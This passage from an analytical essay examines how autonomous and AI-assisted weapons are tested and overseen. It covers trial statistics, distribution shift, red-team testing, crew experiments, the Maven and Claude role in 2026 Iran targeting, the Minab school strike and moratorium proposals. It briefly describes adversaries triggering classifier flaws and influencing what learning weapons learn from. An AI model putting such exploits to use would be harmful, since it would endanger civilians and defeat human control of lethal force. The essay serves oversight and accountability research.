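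Testers could run that many trials on computers, and the directive encourages automated testing and simulation, at least for checking later changes to a weapon. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. A million runs on the Navy's TADMUS simulator would not have revealed the kind of identification error that began the Vincennes disaster. Simulated trials show only how a weapon behaves in the simulation, so testers also need enough live trials to check that the simulation matches reality.

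The trials also have to be independent, and testers can easily get this wrong with video. Suppose they film 300 trucks and take 100 frames of each, giving 30,000 images. If the classifier tends to get all the frames of a given truck right or all of them wrong, they have something closer to 300 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 100. A report that gives only the number of images could overstate the number of independent trials a hundredfold.

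### When the battlefield differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the weapon meets the same mix of situations in the field as in the test. NSPM-11 distinguishes reliability from robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A series of trials without a failure is evidence of reliability, but it may be very weak evidence of robustness.

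Take a classifier that passes 30,000 trials in summer. An army then uses it through the winter in a place where 5% of the vehicles it sees are covered in snow. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of those and 1 in 10,000 of the others. Its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0011,

or about 11 in 10,000. A condition that was absent from the test and is uncommon in the field has made the weapon 11 times worse than the tested bound. More summer trials would not have revealed this.

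Testers can examine each combination of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain and six of vehicle make 120 combinations, and 30,000 trials of each would total 3.6 million trials. In practice, testers have to assume that the classifier performs similarly in some combinations, and if it is opaque they have little basis for choosing which. Saliency maps could help them choose, as in the earlier example of the dirt track, and so could the difficulty ratings that DARPA's ASIMOV programme is seeking.

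The alternative is to use the weapon only in the conditions where it passed testing. The directive requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, and a substantial change in environment or type of target can trigger a new senior review. Restricting use this way is probably the most dependable protection against distribution shift, if someone notices the shift. A commander can see that it has snowed, but she is less likely to know that local farmers have started carrying irrigation pipe on their trucks.

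An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the situations a weapon faces. Suppose a classifier has a flaw that causes an error on one ordinary vehicle in 100,000. A test of 30,000 vehicles would miss the flaw about 74% of the time, and in peacetime it would hardly matter. If an enemy discovers what triggers the flaw and creates those conditions in one encounter out of 100, the resulting errors become 1,000 times more common without any change to the software.

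The directive therefore requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A team that plays the enemy can find flaws that random sampling would miss, and engineers can repair them before the weapon enters service. If the team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because its attempts are not a random sample of what a real enemy will try. For example, 100 failed attempts do not imply that the enemy will succeed less than 3% of the time. The result depends on how skilled the team was, how long it had and what it knew about the system.

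### Software updates and weapons that keep learning

Suppose the testers have their 30,000 clean trials and the developer then releases a new version. The old evidence still applies if the update changes only the colour of a menu and engineers can show that nothing else depends on it. But retraining a neural network may change any of its outputs, including ones that used to be correct.

The directive requires changes made after the initial operational trials to be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. Each new or revised "operating state" needs its own testing, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole weapon. These transitions matter because testers who examined Patriot's automatic mode and its launcher settings separately could have missed the danger in the 2003 order to make launchers ready.

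Before fielding, the reviewers must also verify that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible because targeting faults need quick repair, but each repair creates a new version with a shorter test record and makes old test results less useful. At one trial a minute, 30,000 trials take nearly 21 days of continuous work, so live testing on this scale could not keep up with weekly updates.

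Replaying recorded sensor data is much faster, and it can show whether a new version fails a case that the old one passed. But developers gradually learn what is in the recordings. If they adjust the software after every failure until it passes, a perfect score shows only that they have fixed those cases, and the 3/*n* bound no longer applies. Independent testers need recordings that the developers have not seen.

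Some of the new code may come from AI. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require teams to record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which should help investigators work out which version did what. Reading code is less useful for a neural network, because its behaviour depends mainly on millions of learned numbers that no reviewer can check line by line.

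A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is an extreme case because its behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification establishes what a system did under particular conditions at a particular time. A weapon that updates itself from battlefield data can come to behave differently from the version testers examined, and an enemy can influence the data it learns from. If 100 such drones each learn from their own missions, an army soon has 100 different weapons, all untested. This is a warning about what may come next, since Areej notes that the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not known to adapt in this way.

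She proposes limits on where adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate them. Developers could also collect data from the field, retrain the software in a laboratory and test the result before sending it out. The weapon would adapt more slowly, but all copies would be the same and each version would have a test record. This seems much safer for lethal weapons, unless the enemy changes its methods faster than the laboratory can respond.

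Monitoring also depends on someone finding out what the weapon hit, because strikes that nobody investigated can't be counted as successes. Suppose a weapon makes 10,000 strikes, but ground reports or later video establish the target's identity in only 300. If all 300 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100 at best. It could be higher if the unexamined strikes were in places where mistakes were more likely.

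### Testing the machine together with its crew

The trials so far have tested the machine, but the directive's definition of failure also includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must also verify that the interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive does not specify how to demonstrate this, so reviewers could easily accept weak evidence, such as operators pressing the right buttons and saying they liked the display.

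The Army's 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software could not separate faults in the software from gaps in the crews' training. A better test would run the same recorded air traffic in several ways.

| Run | What it would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Machine alone | How often it labels a friendly aircraft hostile, or a hostile one friendly |
| Crew alone, with the sensor data but no machine identification | What the crew can do without advice |
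| Crew and machine, ordinary traffic | Decision time, workload, and errors the crew adds |
| Crew and machine, with planted machine errors | How many of the machine's errors the crew catches |

The testers should use ordinary crews with the standard training, and different crews should do the runs in different orders so that practice does not favour one condition. Most of the traffic should be friendly, as it was over Iraq. The testers should know the true identity of every aircraft and count attacks on friendly aircraft separately from threats that got through.

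Planted errors are necessary because natural ones may be too rare. Let *m* be the share of friendly aircraft that the machine labels hostile, *c* the share of those false alarms that the crew accepts, and *e* the share of correctly labelled friendly aircraft that the crew attacks anyway. The rate of wrongful attacks per friendly aircraft is

*mc* + (1 − *m*)*e*.

If *m* is 1 in 1,000, *c* is 30% and *e* is 1 in 100,000, the result is about 3 in 10,000. A crew that handled 500 friendly aircraft would have an 86% chance of making no wrongful attack, so the army would learn almost nothing from a test of that size. But testers can measure *m* cheaply by running the machine alone on many recordings. They can then estimate *c* by giving 40 crews five planted false alarms each. If the crews accepted 60 of the 200, the estimate would be 30%, give or take about six percentage points, or more if some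 crews were much more gullible than others.

The same runs would show where to spend money. In this example, halving *m* with better software would reduce wrongful attacks by about as much as halving *c* with better training. The Army could have asked which of these was cheaper for Patriot, and which could be done without making crews reject true alarms.

Planting errors may make the measured *c* too low, because crews who see the machine fail five times in an afternoon will start to watch for failures. In service they might see one failure a year, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people check a consistently accurate machine less carefully. Testers could spread the errors over long shifts, or give some crews only one error and see whether they accept it more often. They should plant the kinds of error that the machine made when it ran alone, since a crew that easily spots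 absurd mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

Such a test would probably predict combat performance better than the experiments on students and online volunteers, because it would use the real crews, displays and procedures. It could not reproduce the fear of being hit, but it would give the senior reviewers a numerical measure of how well the crew and machine perform together, which a specification for the machine alone cannot provide.

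### Faster approval in 2026

Rules help only if the people building the weapons follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, some of them designed to identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that has looked for risks is more likely to find some. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, which is more worrying because monitoring is the main protection against changes that the tests did not cover.

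The guidelines in the survey come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive, which requires monitoring for weapons. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if GAO had picked its 10 at random, a result of three out of 10 would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The staffing figures are more certain. The Pentagon division that helps to teach the guidelines was authorised to hire 10 people and had filled three of the posts by February.

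NSPM-11 calls for faster adoption of AI and criticises "undue bureaucracy", but it also tells agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness and control. It gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and calls for plans for an AI test range. These measures could be valuable if the methods include a required number of independent trials and a way to test crews, but the memorandum does not specify either.

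Other orders focus on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The services must accept each other's existing test results, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk". Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

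Much of this is reasonable. A base without defences can lose people while officials repeat a test that others have already done properly, and pooling the results of two good tests gives a tighter bound than either alone. The risk is treating results from one place as evidence about another. A system may make no errors over an empty desert range and still fail to tell attack drones from light aircraft near a city. The memo allows a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, so whether a new location gets one may depend on whether officials regard it as such a change.

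Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote on 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat has an advantage over any test range because the enemy, the weather and the crew's fear are all real. But units will notice a drone that fails to destroy a tank much sooner than one that destroys the wrong truck, particularly if the only record is a video taken from above. Choosing weapons by their combat record could therefore favour those that attack readily, unless someone also investigates whom they killed.

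Who keeps the record also matters. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says a single task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and reports that a Senate bill would give a new robotics command authority to run its own operational tests. Testers inside such a command would know the weapons and could work quickly. But they would answer to a commander who wants the weapons in service, and they might find it hard to tell that commander that 300 successful trials were not enough.

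## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces were using AI-assisted targeting in combat on a large scale seven months before Hegseth created Project Agincourt. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir, to help choose and plan the strikes. One strike that day destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account of how people and software shared these decisions comes mostly from officials' speeches and anonymous sources.

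### What Maven does and what people do

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, first acknowledged using it for particular strikes in February 2024, when American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version, which combines many sources of intelligence on one map. CENTCOM's copy drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone feed, and an analyst checks the label. If a user selects the target, the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

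Maven also includes large language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other components work together and does not itself recommend targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that it scanned and summarised documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* claims that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This claim seems the weakest, because The Decoder was summarising earlier reports and CSIS gives a similar number for all the targets that Maven helped to strike.

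Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the next day that users could go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". As Klare reports them, neither statement includes a figure for how often the software was right.

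According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Maven speeds up several of these steps, but by Defense One's account it remains a decision-support system.

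CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its best evidence is a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. But CSIS gives no error rate for either cell.

Targeting could plausibly become faster without becoming careless if software saves time on collecting data rather than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes, three of them would go to analysis. A tenfold speed-up would leave 10 minutes, which is still enough for three minutes of analysis if software does most of the collecting. However, an anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a further fivefold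 increase. If the two gains multiply, each target gets two minutes, so analysis time has to fall even if collection takes no time. Cukor's percentages were probably not exact measurements, but they suggest that beyond some point, working faster requires spending less time on analysis.

### What a thousand targets a day implies

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can have checked them properly, but many people work at once, and they may have started long before the war. If *n* teams each spend *H* hours reviewing a list of *N* targets, and each target goes to one team, the average time per target in minutes is

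60*nH*/*N*.

| Teams | Hours each team spends on review | Average time for each of 1,000 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 24 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 48 | 58 minutes |
| 20 | 140 (two weeks of 10-hour days) | 2 hours 48 minutes |

The first and last rows describe the same 1,000 strikes, so the pace alone does not show that review was shallow. Judging that requires knowing how many qualified people worked at each step. Having twenty teams of analysts would help little if five lawyers then had to review all the targets, because each lawyer would have about seven minutes per target even working around the clock.

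One would also need to know how much of the work had been done years earlier. Albergotti's sources say that CENTCOM maintains a target list compiled over decades, and that people check the chosen targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to their lists in the weeks before the war. A site that analysts studied for a month in 2015 may need only a short check that includes a recent picture, while a new site needs the whole process.

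The meaning of "target" is also uncertain. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In May, Cooper told senators that American forces had used 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). The two counts may cover different periods, but they are close enough to suggest that some "targets" are single aim points. If 10 such aim points lie inside one naval base, the same people can review them together.

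Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the school strike told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This is some direct evidence that people had less time than usual, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

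### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* notes that the school also had a public website and appeared on online maps.

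The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said two American Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* says at least three missiles struck.

Casualty figures also differ. In the first week, Stewart and Ali quoted an Iranian diplomat's figure in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Tehran Times gives two later Iranian counts. In July, 25 American senators used a higher total, according to *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

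| Who gave the figure | Where it appeared | Total killed | Children killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Stewart and Ali | Not given | 150 pupils |
| Unnamed Iranian source | Tehran Times | 168 | Not given |
| Minab prosecutor | Tehran Times | 156 | 120 pupils |
| US senators | Senator Gillibrand's office | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

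The later counts of children are similar, and most of the disagreement is about the total. The prosecutor's count of 120 pupils includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although early reports said the school was for girls. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the figures, and the US government had not confirmed a toll either.

### How a school stayed on the target list

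An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

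Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The new walls and football pitch were already there by then. If that date is right, someone may have had a picture of a school and still treated it as a naval building. The old label may have influenced what that person saw, as the F-14 label may have done on the Vincennes. Albergotti points out, though, that reviewers who did not compare older and newer images had little reason to doubt the entry.

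Two further checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional procedure for confirming that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. The other is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, which had become routine but was not mandatory. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth had cut these specialists by roughly 90% across the Pentagon, and from 10 to one at CENTCOM. No specialist reviewed the site. The officials said this was partly because commanders had decided not to involve CENTCOM's team in planning, so more staff alone might not have helped.

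### Whether AI contributed

No published official finding attributes the strike to AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists.

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September said some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this. Critics had first suspected AI of playing a different role. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

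These accounts are largely compatible. People recorded the school as a military building, and software could pass that record on without malfunctioning. If the officials are right, the staff then relied on the machine to catch human errors. Patriot's developers had made the opposite assumption, that crews would catch the machine's errors. In the Minab case, the staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that a person or the software had checked the record, a kind of misplaced trust that the drone and aircraft experiments did not test.

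It is still unclear how the school became a first-day target. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school went onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, while Albergotti's sources think it probably came from the old list. Both could be partly true. In the Los Angeles Times account, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it then appeared among the recommended first-day targets. None of these accounts settles who or what moved the school up the list, which is what matters for judging AI's role.

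Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. That is promising, but judging how well it works would also require the numbers of false alarms and missed errors.

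Even a crude check could be worth having. Suppose five targets in 1,000 are actually civilian sites, and the software flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It would raise about 54 flags, of which only four or five would be correct. If each flag took an extra hour to investigate, 20 teams could clear them all in under three hours. Most flags would be wrong, as with the launcher alarms, but a false alarm would add only an hour of work, while missing a civilian site could lead to a strike on a school.

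### The unpublished investigation

Within days of the strike, American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had attributed the strike to a targeting mistake caused by outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported.

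The senators wrote in July that investigators had reportedly submitted their report in April. But Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The officials quoted in September said it had been nearly complete for several months.

That month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. On Minab, the mission said American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the duty of precaution requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. The mission's reasoning depends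 on what the attackers could have verified, so it would apply whether or not they used AI.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Pentagon's report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike and had refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit the base in Qatar that houses CENTCOM's regional headquarters. No public version of the investigation had appeared by early December.

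Congress may soon have more power to demand one. Democrats have signalled they will investigate the conduct of the war when they take control of both houses next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

### The April doctrine and the September hearing

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets while the investigation was under way. It approved the new text in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described the text that June in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight,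 and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers how AI might be used in future. But a person who monitors actions that AI has begun is on the loop rather than in it, so the official's statement would no longer be true of an attack like those described in the new chapter.

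Few people would object if the AI initiated an action such as turning a satellite camera towards a suspicious convoy while an officer watched. But if it ordered a missile launch, the officer would be in much the same position as a Patriot crew in automatic mode. The passages that Bloomberg quotes do not distinguish between these two kinds of action. Directive 3000.09 makes such a distinction for weapons, but may not cover software that only recommends targets.

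At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. The title of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, summarises their concern. Twenty teams that spend 29 minutes on each target can check about 41 an hour. If software doubles the number of proposed targets, commanders can double the staff, let half the targets wait, or shorten each check to about 14 minutes. Checks can become shorter without anyone deciding to weaken the review, particularly at the start of a war. The Pentagon could address this by setting a minimum time or a minimum standard of evidence for each kind of target, and letting targets wait when staff cannot meet it.

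### Drones that attack without a communications link

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe small drones that attack without a communications link to an operator. Ukraine and Russia both have a strong reason to build them, since jamming can cut the link to an ordinary drone in the last seconds before it hits.

The reports can refer to two quite different kinds of drone. With the first, a pilot selects a truck on her screen and the drone follows the image of that truck after the signal fails. The second flies to an area, searches it and selects a truck without a pilot. Under the American definitions the first is semi-autonomous and the second autonomous, but a video of the explosion could look the same. An investigator would need the drone's software or onboard records to tell them apart, and the drone usually destroys itself along with the target. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason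 to exaggerate what their products can do. A report that a drone attacked after losing its link is therefore much easier to believe than a claim that it selected its own target, unless there is evidence of what the operator had selected before launch. Without ground evidence about the targets, neither kind of report can be used to estimate how often such drones attack the wrong people.

### The records needed to measure human review

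For the Iran campaign, researchers would need a record of each proposed target, including the ones that people rejected. A list of strikes alone would leave out every case in which review worked. For each target, the useful records would be:

- the age and source of the intelligence, and what the software displayed, with the version in use
- who reviewed the target, for how long, and which images and documents they opened
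- what they changed, rejected or sent back for more information
- what was really there, established afterwards for a random sample of both struck and rejected targets

Researchers would need the last item because a low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were very good or that reviewers approved nearly all of them regardless of quality.

The sample would have to be large, because by the 3/*n* bound, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen targets would still be compatible with about 130 mistakes among 13,000. The known errors cannot replace such a sample. Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions, but the number of investigations is not the number of mistakes. An official told The Intercept that hundreds of cases from Iran may be waiting for CENTCOM's one remaining civilian-harm specialist, who had not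 yet finished the cases from Yemen.

Some of these records probably exist, because Maven's users validate labels, choose weapons and order strikes inside the program. None has become public. The senators asked for the complete Minab investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026). Neither was public by that date.

The military can release a partial account when it chooses to. The Army briefed the families of six soldiers killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait on 1 March, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* draws on a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages that the Army had not published. After an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon released one page of findings. The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* reports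 that the full investigation came out only in 2023, after the New York Times sued. A full report on Minab could show how long people looked at one target and what they saw. Measuring the quality of review across the campaign would require the same records for targets that nobody has yet had reason to investigate.

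## Proposals to pause autonomous weapons while research is done

Collecting good records of how people review targets would take years, and armies can put new weapons into service in the meantime. Since 2013 several researchers and a UN official have proposed a moratorium, which would pause some work on autonomous weapons or their use. None of these proposals would have prevented the Minab strike, because they do not cover decision-support software such as Maven.

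### What each proposal would halt

Two months after the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons, the ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013) that the directive should have declared a five-year moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons. This would have given the United States time to discuss the legal problems with its allies and warned manufacturers that they had no ready buyer. But he admitted that nobody expected autonomous weapons capable of precise targeting within five years, so the Pentagon would have given up little. He also doubted that a moratorium would reassure other countries.

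Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in April 2013. Righetti et al. (2018) date the international debate on autonomous weapons from that report. Heyns asked each state to declare its own moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework for them.

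Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, supports a moratorium until researchers can show that autonomous weapons are "safe and effective" (Arkin, 2020, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*). To meet his threshold, they must do better than soldiers at avoiding noncombatant casualties. If they cannot reduce such harm, he would ban them. He doesn't give a deadline, a test method or a figure for how well soldiers do.

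In 2019 Arkin, Leslie Kaelbling, Stuart Russell, Dorsa Sadigh, Paul Scharre, Bart Selman and Toby Walsh wrote *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They disagreed about autonomous weapons, and Russell and Walsh had campaigned for a ban. The group proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons against people. The moratorium would not cover weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, or research on reducing harm to noncombatants. States could make exceptions, such as for supervised defences around an occupied base.

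| Proposal | What it would halt | How long | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallach | American deployment | Five years | The date |
| Heyns | Testing, production, acquisition and use, state by state | No fixed period | An international framework |
| Arkin | Use in war | No fixed period | Evidence that the weapons harm fewer noncombatants than soldiers do |
| The 2019 roadmap | Development, deployment, transfer and use against people | Five years, renewable | The date, unless states renew it |

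A fixed end date is easy to apply, but it does not depend on what researchers have learned. If the Pentagon had declared Wallach's moratorium in November 2012, it would have expired in November 2017, before DARPA's Explainable AI programme had produced most of its results. Heyns's moratorium would still be in force, because states have not agreed on a framework. It would also have halted testing, which is hard to reconcile with Arkin's proposal. Nobody could show that a weapon outperforms soldiers without testing it.

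The roadmap's exemption for research avoids that problem, but its exemption for vehicles leaves a large gap. A drone that searches a district for rocket launchers would fall outside the moratorium because it attacks vehicles, even though it could mistake a family's truck for a launcher and kill everyone inside. The moratorium would not have covered the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 either.

### The roadmap's research agenda

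Besides the moratorium, the seven researchers proposed principles for human involvement in the use of force, measures against accidental escalation, and steps to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists. They also wanted states to fund research in four areas.

- **Moral engagement.** How can designers and commanders keep people thinking about what they are doing when they use force? Studies of the "moral buffer" and of how interfaces affect operators' sense of responsibility belong here.
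- **Risk assessment.** Could the weapons cause harm on a large scale, start or escalate a war by accident, or make leaders readier to fight? This also includes the danger that rivals misjudge each other's strength because they cannot tell how good the other side's software is.
- **Reliability and security.** How can engineers ensure that a weapon works as intended, including when an enemy tries to deceive it or take control of it?
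- **Verification and explanation.** How can engineers specify what a weapon should do, check that it does so, explain its behaviour and describe the conditions in which it fails?

Naval and air-defence researchers, DARPA's contractors and weapons testers have worked on parts of this agenda. Risk assessment differs from the other parts because it concerns whole armies and governments. A trial with 40 crews can show how often they accept a false alarm, but not whether a president would be more willing to start a war if no American soldiers had to fight in it.

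The agenda also leaves states to choose what to fund first. Five years is not long for this kind of research. The Navy's TADMUS programme ran for most of the 1990s and tested its main display on only eight teams.

### How to rank research during a pause

One reasonable criterion is the expected reduction in wrongful deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians a year in some kind of mission. One project has a 50% chance of cutting that by 20%, with results ready in two years. Another has a 10% chance of cutting it by 60%, with results ready in six years. Once its results are ready, the first would save an expected 10 lives a year and the second six. Over a decade, the expected totals are 80 lives for the first and 24 for the second, because the first project's results could be used for eight years and the second's for only four.

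Whether research needs combat data is a separate criterion. Research that depends on records from a war has to wait until the war happens and the military releases the records, as with the Pentagon's report on Minab.

Research can also make weapons more usable. If better software cuts wrongful attacks per mission by 20% and commanders respond by flying 30% more missions, total wrongful attacks rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Commanders might have good reasons for the extra missions, so this is not an argument against all such research, but it does favour projects that also help people who already use machine advice.

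The following ranking and the judgements behind it are the author's own. No moratorium proposal contains them, and the times are rough estimates.

| Rank | Research | Expected reduction in wrongful deaths | Time to a usable result | Need for combat data | Risk of making weapons more usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crew experiments | High | One to three years | Low | Medium |
| 2 | Human baselines | Low directly, but an exit test needs them | One to two years | Low to medium | Low |
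| 3 | Test methods | High for future weapons | Three to five years | Medium | High |
| 4 | Explanation tools | Uncertain for crews, moderate for testers | Some now, dependable ones much later | Low | Medium |

Crew experiments come first because armies already rely on decision support, and all of these pauses would leave it in use. The experiments can also produce results quickly, because a trial like Oregon State's test of its review procedure, but with targeting staff, could be run in peacetime using recorded cases and planted errors.

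Human baselines measure how often trained people make wrongful attacks under stated conditions. They save few lives by themselves, but without them nobody can tell whether a machine does better than a soldier. A well-designed crew experiment already includes runs without machine advice, so it can also supply much of the baseline. If states had to decide next year whether to end a pause, baselines should become the top research priority.

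Test methods could well save more lives in the long run than either of the first two. They rank third because they take longer, and because a convincing test is what an army needs to get an autonomous weapon approved. Approval is good if the weapon is safer than the people it replaces, but a test that misses the conditions in which a weapon fails could get an unsafe one approved.

Explanation tools rank last mainly because their benefits in DARPA's programme depended heavily on the task and the user. They would rank higher if they were intended only for testers.

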